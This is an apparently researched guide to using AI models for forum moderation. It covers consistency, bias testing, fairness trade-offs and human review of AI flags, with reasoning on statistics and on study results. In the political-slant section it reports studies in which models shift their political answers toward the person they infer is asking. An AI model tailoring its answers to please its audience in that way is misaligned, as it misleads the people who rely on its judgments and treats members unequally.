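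Many of these disputes involved a person correcting a bot. One filter for a banned topic removed a comment because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". It is hard to say how often people disagreed with each other, because two counts are difficult to reconcile. Cases involving only human moderators made up 54% of the disputed decisions, or about 7% of all decisions. But Alipour and colleagues also looked at who acted first and last in each dispute. A bot acted first and a person last in 87% of disputes, and people acted both first and last in only 8%. Disagreements between people could therefore account for well under 7% of all decisions.

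It could also be too low, because a dispute appears in the logs only if a second moderator looks at the case. The 24 subreddits were also mostly political or controversial, and had chosen to publish their logs. The example forum would do better to measure how often its own moderators disagree, by having two of them judge the same 100 test cases without seeing each other's answers. It should compare their disagreement rate with the AI's flip rate between two wordings, not all five, because more wordings give the AI more chances to change its answer.

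Alipour and colleagues also tested six models on 24,000 cases. Each model received a comment with the subreddit's description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The table shows macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights performance on approvals and removals equally. A coin toss would score about 0.5 at best.

| Model | Undisputed decisions by people | People disagreed with each other | Disputes involving a bot |
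|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

On cases where people disagreed, no model did noticeably better than chance. This is partly because the researchers treated the last decision as correct, so when two moderators disagreed, the first was always counted as wrong, although she may have had good reasons. The scores on undisputed cases are more worrying, because the models still did only slightly better than chance even without this scoring problem.

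Alipour and colleagues argue that better models may not solve this, because disputed comments are inherently harder to judge from their text. They measured this difficulty with a small, older model, so their results may partly reflect that model's limits. A more convincing reason is that comments often lack the necessary information. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and whether someone is trolling depends on their intent. Even an excellent model can't determine the intent behind "Keanu moment", one of the disputed comments, from its text.

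On disputed cases, Llama 70B's chance of matching a human moderator also varied by community, typically from 46% to 60% between subreddits. So a forum can't assume that a model tested elsewhere will behave the same way on its own posts.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Three of the 15 models in the insurance experiments gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. An AI that removed every post would also have a flip rate of zero. A low flip rate is necessary for treating like cases alike, but moderators have to check separately whether the rulings are right.

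Repeating a question and taking the majority answer has the same limitation. If each run has a probability p of being right, a majority of five runs is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This arithmetic explains why the five-judge panel's majority accuracy rose to 94% on ordinary cases and fell to 32% on hard ones. With 101 runs that are each right 40% of the time, the chance that the majority is right falls to about 2%. Voting selects the answer the model gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely.

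An average accuracy of 80% can hide such cases. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on 80 easy posts and 40% of the time on 20 hard ones. On average, a single run gets 72 of the easy posts and 8 of the hard ones right, or 80 in total. A majority vote of five runs gets about 79 of the easy posts right but only 6 of the hard ones, so members with hard cases do worse than with a single run. The total is about 86, not the 94 expected if the AI had an 80% chance of being right on every post.

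Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered 169 questions about radiology. A correct majority typically included 88% of the models, and an incorrect one 56%. In a few cases most models still agreed on a wrong answer. Radiology questions also have correct answers that experts can establish, while a forum's members may simply disagree about what counts as promotion.

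A model's consistent answers can hide disagreement among people. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked each model every question 20 times and compared the answers with those of 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and half ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Suppose a model answers "24 hours" 20 times in a row, while people's answers range from 12 to 72 hours. The model is consistent, but a moderator who saw only its answers would think the question was settled.

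### Making rulings more stable

Keeping the same model version only prevents changes between versions, and a forum that rents its model may not be able to do it. The forum would also miss improvements, such as GPT-5's greater consistency when the wording changes.

A standard question form stops rulings from depending on which moderator typed the question. It also prevents "prompt shopping", or rewording a question until the answer suits the person asking. Kruse proposes a bot with a locked prompt for this reason. But the model is still just as sensitive to wording. If an equally good question would have reversed the ruling, the member has still lost because of the wording, and nobody will notice.

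Moderators should therefore run the wording test before they choose the standard question. In the insurance experiments, models departed from their own majority answer least often when asked a plain yes-or-no question and most often when asked whether they disagreed with a statement. Alipour and colleagues tried 11 prompts on four models and got the best results from three of them by asking for the answer in a fixed data format. The choice of prompt mattered less than half as much for Qwen 32B as for Qwen 7B, although the larger model was also from a newer generation.

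Repeated runs are more useful for finding unstable cases than for deciding them. If the AI would return "remove" 60% of the time, five runs will produce a split verdict 91% of the time. If it would return "remove" 99% of the time, they will split only about 5% of the time. The moderators can also run five different wordings once each, which tests for the effects of sampling and wording together. Either way, the forum pays for 10,000 rulings a month instead of 2,000.

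It can then send the split cases to people. At the estimated 60 a month, each of the eight moderators would get seven or eight. Since moderators also disagree about hard cases, Alipour and colleagues suggest sending these to several moderators or to more experienced ones. In their data, a moderator who reversed a colleague had been in the role 51 days longer on average. That may show better judgment, or only that newer moderators don't like to overrule longer-serving ones. Having two moderators judge each case independently, with a third to break ties, would avoid relying on seniority. If many split cases depend on how people read the same word, the members should clarify the rule.

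The random posts that moderators judge each month without seeing the AI's verdict can reveal errors that the AI makes consistently, which repeated runs will miss.

Testing again after each model update shows whether the earlier results still hold, and a monthly test can catch changes that the provider didn't announce. The moderators need to decide beforehand how many changed verdicts should prompt an investigation. Suppose that about 3 of the 100 test verdicts normally differ from one month to the next. If the moderators investigate whenever 8 or more differ, they will have a false alarm in about 1% of months. If an update raised the expected number to 12, they would investigate 92% of the time.

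If moderators keep editing the prompt until it handles the same 100 test cases correctly, the prompt may fit those cases but fail on new ones. They should keep a second set of cases that they never use for editing, and replace some of the cases in both sets as the forum's posts change.

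## Testing for bias

A low flip rate doesn't rule out bias, because an AI can be consistently harsher on some members than on others. To find such a bias, moderators have to compare how the AI treats different members.

Bias can enter through the text the model learned from, the developer's tuning, the community's prompt, or the past decisions that moderators supply as examples. The source matters because a forum can rewrite its own prompt but can't retrain a model it rents. A rule can also be biased as drafted, and then even an AI that applies it perfectly will produce biased rulings.

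### Bias from the training text

Models are trained on less of some kinds of writing than others, so members who use a dialect, a second language or their own group's slang are more likely to have innocent posts removed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. In 2021, another team found that a widely used scoring service rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

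Those systems are older than today's language models, but the bias persists. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models and found that all of them gave a higher probability to continuing a text in standard American English, even when the text so far was in African American English. Those probabilities don't show how many posts a forum's members would lose.

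Sabadin and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual moderation models, in eleven languages. The tests paired hateful sentences with harmless ones that look similar, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system told the two apart less well than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which widened the gap between languages. Two of the three authors work for a safety company, but others can check the result because the test suites are public.

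Bias can also hurt the people a rule should protect. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested models on hateful sentences that differed only in the group they targeted. Two models missed hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A forum would not detect this bias if it counted only wrongful removals.

### The preference for AI-written text

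Members who write without AI may be at a disadvantage when a model chooses between two texts. In *AI-AI Bias*, a 2024 preprint published in *PNAS* in 2025, Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product or research paper. The published version added films.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the published results from the original counts. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The models' preference therefore can't be explained by most people finding GPT-4's descriptions better.

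Żatuchin also checked whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the general preference for AI text would predict. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so there may be no such effect. Switching to another model therefore probably won't help a forum. If Ana writes her own statement and Ben has a chatbot write his, Ben may gain an advantage whichever model prepares the case.

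The advantage could be smaller in practice, because the five models are now old and choosing a product description is much simpler than settling a dispute. Reducing both statements to plain lists of claims should shrink the advantage further. Żatuchin cites a related experiment in which rewriting two answers in the same style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

### Bias from the developer's tuning

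After the initial training, developers tune a model to be helpful and to avoid what they consider harmful. This is a problem for communities with unusual norms, whose rules may allow what the model was trained to avoid. Fans of competitive video games may enjoy trading insults, for example, and members of a health forum need to discuss sex frankly.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested whether models can follow such rules. They wrote separate rules for news comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Each set banned a few kinds of behaviour and allowed everything else. More than 20 models judged 2,000 pieces of text under each set. GPT-4.1's flags were correct 72% of the time under the shopping rules, but only 51% of the time under the esports rules, which allow most insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may react to how toxic the words sound instead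 of applying the rule they were given.

Part of the drop may simply come from differences in how many texts break each set of rules. The shopping rules ban all insults, the most common kind of abuse in the test, so more of the texts probably break them. As with the forum's removals, a larger share of flags will be wrong when breaches are rarer, even if the AI is just as good at recognising breaches.

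The answer key is another weakness, because three language models labelled the texts and people decided only the cases in which all three disagreed. If the models are all biased against allowing insults, the answer key contains the same bias that the test is meant to detect.

Better instructions helped only slightly. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average score across six models by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Many of the tested models now have successors, which may follow unusual rules better. To check whether a newer model does, a community can collect 100 posts that the community's rules allow but most sites would remove, and count how many the model flags.

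### Political slant

Political slant seems to come from both training and tuning. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study by Ceron and colleagues, who classified the political content of data used at both stages and found that most of it leaned left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), a position paper, argues that developers' goals make this lean unavoidable.

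*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that this lean depends partly on who appears to be asking. The six models it tested leaned left by default but moved right when the prompt said that a conservative Republican was asking. The models that leaned furthest left moved the most. In a follow-up, the models predicted which answer the person asking would prefer. With no information about the person, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, close to the 87% when the person was a progressive Democrat. Some of the measured lean may therefore come from models adapting their answers to an assumed audience.

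If so, a forum could shift its AI's politics by describing its members in the prompt, and members with other views would be at a disadvantage. But these studies mostly measured models' answers to political questions. They don't show how often a model would wrongly remove a conservative's or a socialist's post.

### Bias from the community's prompt

Moderators can unintentionally add bias themselves. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, told six commercial models that they were talking to a member of one of 50 demographic groups. The researchers put this information either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's operator writes and its users usually can't see. They then asked the models to describe each group.

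In five of the six models, the negativity of the descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt said that the user was a socialist, but described centrists neutrally when the user's message said so.

This comparison is flawed because only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The difference may therefore come from the wording as well as the position. The models date from 2024, and the experiment did not involve moderation.

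Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models judge whether content was harmful while playing characters with extreme political views. Overall accuracy barely changed, but how readily the models called content harmful varied with the character's politics, and on political content they tended to defend their character's side. A forum could get a similar effect from a prompt that begins "You are a long-standing member who is tired of spam". The total number of mistakes might stay the same while more of them affected newcomers.

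### Bias from past decisions

Precedents can pass the moderators' own bias on to the AI. Leaving out posters' names and join dates may not prevent this, because newcomers often write things like "Hi, first post here".

Testing the AI against the same past decisions it was given as examples hides bias, because every mistake it copies from them counts as a correct answer. Before a community uses old decisions as examples, two moderators should judge a sample of them again without seeing the author or the original ruling.

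### Paired cases

A paired test gives the AI two versions of the same case that differ only in a trait that should not matter. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) did this by putting a line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before otherwise identical requests for advice. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) used the same approach to test moderation, adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts. This changed some of the hate-speech rulings made by four models. The published version (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of changed rulings varied between ethnicities and that larger models were more robust.

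To test for bias against newcomers, the forum's moderators could take 200 old posts and make two versions of each. One says that the author joined last week, and the other says eight years ago. Suppose the AI gives these rulings:

| Newcomer's version | Veteran's version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 70 |
| Flagged | Not flagged | 24 |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 10 |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 96 |

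Only the 34 pairs with different rulings say anything about bias. If the join date made no difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to go against the veteran as against the newcomer, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10, in either direction, is

p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{10} C(34, k) / 2³⁴

where C(34, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 34. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.025, so an AI that ignored join dates would produce such a result about once in 40 tests.

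This result is fairly good evidence that the AI treats newcomers more harshly. It flagged their versions 7 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13 points, so the bias could be trivial or serious. The p-value is not the probability that the AI is fair. The result also doesn't show which rulings were right. The AI may be too strict with newcomers or too lenient with veterans, and moderators have to read the 34 posts to find out.

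Testing many traits produces false alarms. If moderators test 20 traits that make no difference and treat any p-value below 0.05 as a bias, they have about a 64% chance of wrongly finding at least one bias. They should retest any surprising result on new posts before acting on it.

Some traits, such as dialect, are harder to vary in test posts than a join date. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* notes that machine-made versions of the dialect provoke less bias than real writing does. Members who use a dialect should therefore write their own versions of the test posts.

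### When there are too few cases

A small test can easily miss a real bias, so finding nothing doesn't show that the AI is unbiased. If the AI's true bias were exactly as large as the one in the table, a test with 200 pairs would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 60% of the time, and a test with 50 pairs would do so about one time in eight. With 50 pairs, the two rulings might differ in only eight pairs, and even a seven-to-one split among those would give a p-value of 0.07.

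Moderators can make more pairs by editing old posts, but a paired test detects only bias linked to the traits they thought to vary, so they also need to check the AI's rulings on real posts. They judge a sample of these posts without seeing the author or the AI's ruling. They then compare groups by the share of posts that broke no rule but were flagged by the AI, and the share of breaches that it missed.

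The rates of wrongful flags and missed abuse both matter. Sabadin and colleagues found that if only wrongful flags count, the language a system handles worst can appear to get the fairest treatment. A system that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it, which spares innocent authors but leaves abuse in place.

Bias against a small group can take months to detect from real posts because the group posts so little. Suppose members who write in a second language contribute 20 innocent posts a month, and the AI wrongly flags 10% of them, compared with 5% of everyone else's. The moderators would need nearly 200 of those posts, or nine to ten months' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be better to act on a plausible complaint sooner, for example by having a person read every flagged post from that group.

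### Why fairness measures conflict

An AI can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose newcomers and established members each write 1,000 posts a month as a group, and the newcomers break the rules three times as often. In both groups, the AI catches 80% of the posts that break the rules and flags 5% of the posts that don't.

| | Newcomers | Established members |
|---|---|---|
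| Posts that break a rule | 60 | 20 |
| Breaches flagged | 48 | 16 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 47 | 49 |
| Share of innocent posts flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all posts flagged | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 49% | 75% |

The AI is equally likely to flag an innocent post whether a newcomer or an established member wrote it. But newcomers can complain that it flags more of their posts, and established members that three-quarters of the flags against them are wrong.

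Changing the AI to satisfy one complaint makes another measure worse. To make flags equally reliable for both groups while catching 80% of breaches, the AI would have to wrongly flag only 1.6% of established members' innocent posts. Newcomers' innocent posts would then be three times as likely to be flagged as established members'. As long as the AI flags some innocent posts and the groups break rules at different rates, the forum can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

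For post removals, the best measure of fairness seems to be whether innocent authors in each group face the same risk of losing a post, because members can't control how often others in their group break the rules. The forum should also check that the AI catches a similar share of breaches in each group. The forum should be wary of using differences in recorded breach rates to justify different treatment, because moderators who watched newcomers more closely would have caught more of their breaches. Members should choose the measure before they see the results, or each group will favour the one that supports its case.

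### When many communities share a model

Moving to another forum doesn't help a member much if both forums use the same AI. Suppose three radio forums each wrongly reject 5% of innocent posts. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject about one innocent post in 8,000. If they use the same model with similar rules, they could all reject as many as one in 20.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of this problem to Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. They showed that when decision-makers share a scoring method, it can look best to each of them and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less precise judgments would, because its failures occur together.

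Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly.

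Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had instead picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, since even perfect judges would reject the same people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about models that fail on the same questions, which may be the difficult ones. Whether agreement is excessive depends on how much one would expect without shared bias.

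### Which remedies work

Hiding members' names and join dates is easy and should prevent most bias based on them. Ordinary software can still apply a rule that depends on account age. But a post's dialect remains visible, and sometimes a post is acceptable because of its author's background. In Sap and colleagues' study, people who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. A forum should therefore hide traits that its rules ignore, unless they change what a post means.

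Rewriting the prompt can remove a bias that came from the prompt, but it is less reliable against a bias from training. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves. When they added definitions of friendly and hostile uses to the prompts of general-purpose models, GPT-4o's and Gemma 2's rulings moved closer to the annotators' majority view, but Llama 3's got worse.

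When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a moderation model, that friendly uses do not break the rules, its score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. This apparent success was misleading because the model had become more lenient towards both kinds of post. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points for friendly uses and 6 for hostile ones. A forum that checked only the friendly posts would think it had removed a bias, without noticing that it had also let more abuse through. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that adjusting a model's internal signals works better than prompting, but this requires access that a forum doesn't have when it rents a model.

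Combining models can help where their biases differ. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems rated the same hateful sentences about different groups. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary, the systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class and personal interests. A second model is therefore more likely to expose a bias against people with a particular hobby than a bias that most models share.

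Panels of members know things that no model can read in a post, but they don't provide a single correct answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of the targeted groups judge the 300 posts that Chance and Chang later used. The members' agreement with each other was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 21 people completed the task, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people working in AI, so other members might agree more or less.

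This also weakens one of Chance and Chang's findings. The models did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, but the annotators also agreed least about that word. When people barely agree, their majority vote is an unreliable standard, so some of the models' apparent failures may be reasonable readings. A forum would do better to ask a panel which traits should be irrelevant and which posts are contested, and to publish the split in the panel's votes as well as the majority view.

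### Compared with human moderators

People are biased too. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. The annotators were not volunteer moderators, but nothing suggests that moderators are free of such bias.

If the forum's eight moderators divide posts evenly, one moderator's dislike of newcomers affects about one in eight newcomers' posts, while an AI's bias can affect them all. Dividing the posts doesn't limit the bias if all eight moderators dislike newcomers, perhaps because they are all long-standing members.

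An AI is also easier to test than a moderator, who will recognise the second version of a post and give it the same ruling. The forum can get around this by giving each moderator 50 randomly assigned posts from the 200 pairs, never both versions of the same one. Differences in strictness between moderators will make the result less precise than the AI's. But if the moderators flag the newcomers' versions 15 percentage points more often and the AI does so 7 points more often, the AI may be the fairer choice for newcomers, even though it is also biased.

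## Human review of the AI's work

In most of the safeguards described so far, the AI flags a post, drafts a rule or prepares a case, and a moderator checks the output, can change it, and makes the final decision. This review improves decisions only if the moderator notices the AI's mistakes. Otherwise she only adds a signature, and there is the same worry about arbitrators who sign AI-drafted awards.

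### Checking or signing

People approved things without properly checking them long before AI. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a contest. The Los Angeles Superior Court gets as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, and its staff have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 requests that the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for example because the debt was too old, and awarded less money in 10%. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

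*The Agentic Economy* (2026) warns against relying on a "symbolic approver" who lacks time, competence or authority. The court's staff lacked time. The forum's moderators each have only 20 flagged posts a month to review, and they know things a post doesn't reveal, such as that its author repairs radios for free. They may still lack authority if the founder chose the AI and complains whenever somebody overrules it.

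### Where the 80% figure comes from

The Next Web's claim that people accept AI outputs 80% of the time goes back to *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School preprint, but the paper's figure is narrower. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

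People opened the chatbot for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right. The 80% figure therefore covers only wrong answers that people had chosen to ask for. Across all three of the paper's experiments, people followed such answers 73.2% of the time.

Wrong advice from the chatbot made people less accurate. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right, compared with 31% when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers and 71% when it was set to give right ones. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

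If the forum's moderators followed the AI at the rates in the first experiment, they would approve about 59 of its 64 correct flags and 77 of its 96 wrong ones. Mistakes would make up 56% of removals, only slightly less than the 60% without review. Moderators would probably do better, because they have practice and most posts aren't designed to trick them. But a queue shows them the AI's assessment of every post, whether or not they want it.

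Expertise seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and laypeople an AI's suggestions on tutoring decisions. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the laypeople 75.5%. People who saw no suggestions also made mistakes on these questions, but significantly fewer.

Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting doubt. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. With the AI, people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and how often they admitted they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. A forum moderator who admits she doesn't know can ask a colleague.

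There is much less evidence on judges, arbitrators and moderators. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI advice to judges and found that it had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may therefore be more likely to ignore the advice than to follow it blindly, but Dyevre also found large gaps in the research on how judges respond.

There is guidance for arbitrators but apparently no experiment. Legal Futures' *Arbitrators who use AI warned against “cognitive inertia”* reports on guidelines under which they should independently verify AI-generated information. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes a late-2024 survey, with 219 responses from members of the US National Academy of Arbitrators, that found little use of AI.

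No one appears to have published an experiment on volunteer moderators either. In the subreddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, moderators often reversed bots' actions, but the logs can't show how many of the bots' mistakes moderators missed.

### Helping reviewers catch mistakes

Telling reviewers more about the AI's reasoning and reliability is easier than getting them to weigh the evidence themselves, but it is less dependable. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, apparently because they made people trust the AI more.

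One way to make reviewers think is to have them decide before they see the AI's answer. The forum's queue contains only posts that the AI flagged, so moderators would know its verdict even if it were hidden. The queue would also have to include posts that the AI left alone. Each moderator records her own verdict, then sees the AI's and can change her mind.

Reasons help more when a reviewer can check them quickly. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether each legal requirement is satisfied and links the recommendation to quotations in the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned each student to work with or without the assistant, and had each review 12 cases. Average accuracy was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it. The assisted students were also about a quarter faster and caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

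However, the assistant alone was about 93% accurate, so most of the gain may have come from following its advice. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff average four.

In another experiment, reviewers did better when they saw only a fact-checking AI's evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. On the sentences the fact-checking AI was least sure about, showing people its search results and quotations helped when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. But as people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the fuller assistance made them less accurate.

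For the forum, this suggests highlighting "link in my profile" in the post and the relevant words in the rule, but leaving out the paragraph arguing that the post is an advertisement. It also suggests checking every few months whether moderators still do better with the highlights.

Feedback and rewards help too. Participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 20% when Shaw and Nave paid them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. At that rate, the forum's moderators would approve about 55 wrong flags instead of 77. But volunteer moderators aren't paid, and usually nobody can tell them immediately whether a ruling was right.

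Seeded errors can provide that feedback. The moderators take copies of old posts that two of them agreed were acceptable, put them in the queue as if the AI had flagged them, and afterwards tell the reviewer which ones were seeded. No member loses a post, because the copies aren't live.

The example forum has little need for seeding yet. Since 60% of its AI's flags are wrong, a moderator who approves 90% of them clearly isn't checking. Seeding becomes more useful as the AI improves. If only 3 of its 160 flags were wrong, each moderator would see a wrong flag about once every two or three months and might stop looking for them.

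### Sending only doubtful cases to people

If a person can't review everything, she can review just the cases the AI is unsure about. Jain and colleagues found that this worked for fact-checking. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 60%. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving them the evidence raised it to 91.3%.

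Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, got a much weaker result with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, on questions ranging from expert knowledge to detecting deception. Sending doubtful questions to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence couldn't be used to find them, because it was about as confident when wrong as when right.

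This kind of sorting works only if the AI's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong and the reviewers have knowledge the AI lacks. Moderators are more likely to have such knowledge than strangers answering exam questions. The forum can test the AI's confidence by comparing how often moderators overturn its confident and unconfident verdicts. If they overturn both equally often, its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts they should read.

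### The posts nobody looks at

Even perfect review of the queue misses the breaches that never reach it. The forum's AI flags 160 posts and leaves 1,840 up, including 16 that break the rule. If moderators check 100 of those 1,840 at random, they will find on average

100 × 16 / 1,840 ≈ 0.87 breaches

Reviewers will find no missed breaches in about 41% of months. That shouldn't reassure them much, because even with 53 missed breaches, one sample in 20 would contain none of them.

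With a small sample, moderators also take longer to notice that the AI has got worse. Suppose an update doubles the number of missed breaches to 32. They would then find an average of 1.7 in the monthly check instead of 0.9, a difference too small to notice in a single month. After six months, they would have found about ten instead of the expected five.

They can find more missed breaches by checking the posts where misses are likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 missed breaches are among 200 posts that members reported, that contain a word from the old filter, or that got different verdicts when the AI judged them twice. Checking 100 of those 200 would find about six. The random check is still necessary because only it can find breaches outside that group, such as those the AI confidently passed and no one reported. The moderators should count the two samples separately, or they will greatly overestimate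 how much the AI misses.

### Whether AI saves work

Schneider writes that researchers at Metagov, a group that studies online governance, argue that adding AI to governance "likely just displaces effort" from running a community's activities to managing the bots. His essay gives no measurements, so the claim is better treated as a warning than a finding.

*The Last Human Gate* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that AI agents can gradually replace people in governance reviews. It tested agents on these reviews in a controlled environment, where they completed entire projects. But it says any saving has to account for the people who operate and maintain the system and handle its exceptions.

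The table does this for the example forum. It allows three minutes for each flagged post, instead of the one minute assumed earlier, because the moderator has to read the thread, check the highlighted words and write a reason. The last two rows are also assumptions.

| Monthly work with the AI | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging flagged posts | 160 at three minutes | 8 hours |
| Checking posts the AI left up | 200 at one minute | 3 hours 20 minutes |
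| Second opinions on hard cases | 20 at three minutes | 1 hour |
| Running tests, keeping the log and publishing results | – | 3 hours |
| Total | – | 15 hours 20 minutes |

Without the AI, reading all 2,000 posts would take about 36 hours, if the 80 breaches also took three minutes each. The AI therefore saves more than half the work, which is a lot for volunteers but much less than the 90% it saves if only the reading is counted.

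On a smaller forum, with 400 posts a month, moderators could read everything in a little over seven hours. Using the AI would take them about eight hours if they also checked 200 unflagged posts, including three hours to run and test the system. Checking only 40 unflagged posts would save them nearly two hours compared with reading everything, but they would then take much longer to notice that the AI had got worse. On these assumptions, Schneider's warning is right for the smaller forum but wrong for the larger one.

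The remaining work may also fall on fewer people. The volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, software for drawing charts, banned AI contributions. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes one of them, Tim Hoffman, as saying that AI makes code easy to produce, but a few core developers still have to review it by hand. Congressional lawyers who repair AI-written bills have a similar complaint. On the forum, whoever understands the bot will probably do most of the three hours of testing and record-keeping, so the moderators should take turns.

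### A monthly review routine

| Task | On the example forum |
|---|---|
| Log | For every ruling: the post, the rule and prompt in force, the model's version and settings, the AI's verdict and quoted words, and the moderator's verdict before and after seeing the AI's |
| Check in full | Every flagged post, every proposed suspension of a member, every draft ruling in a dispute, and every change to the prompt or model |
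| Sample | Of the posts left up, 100 at random and 100 where a miss is likely |
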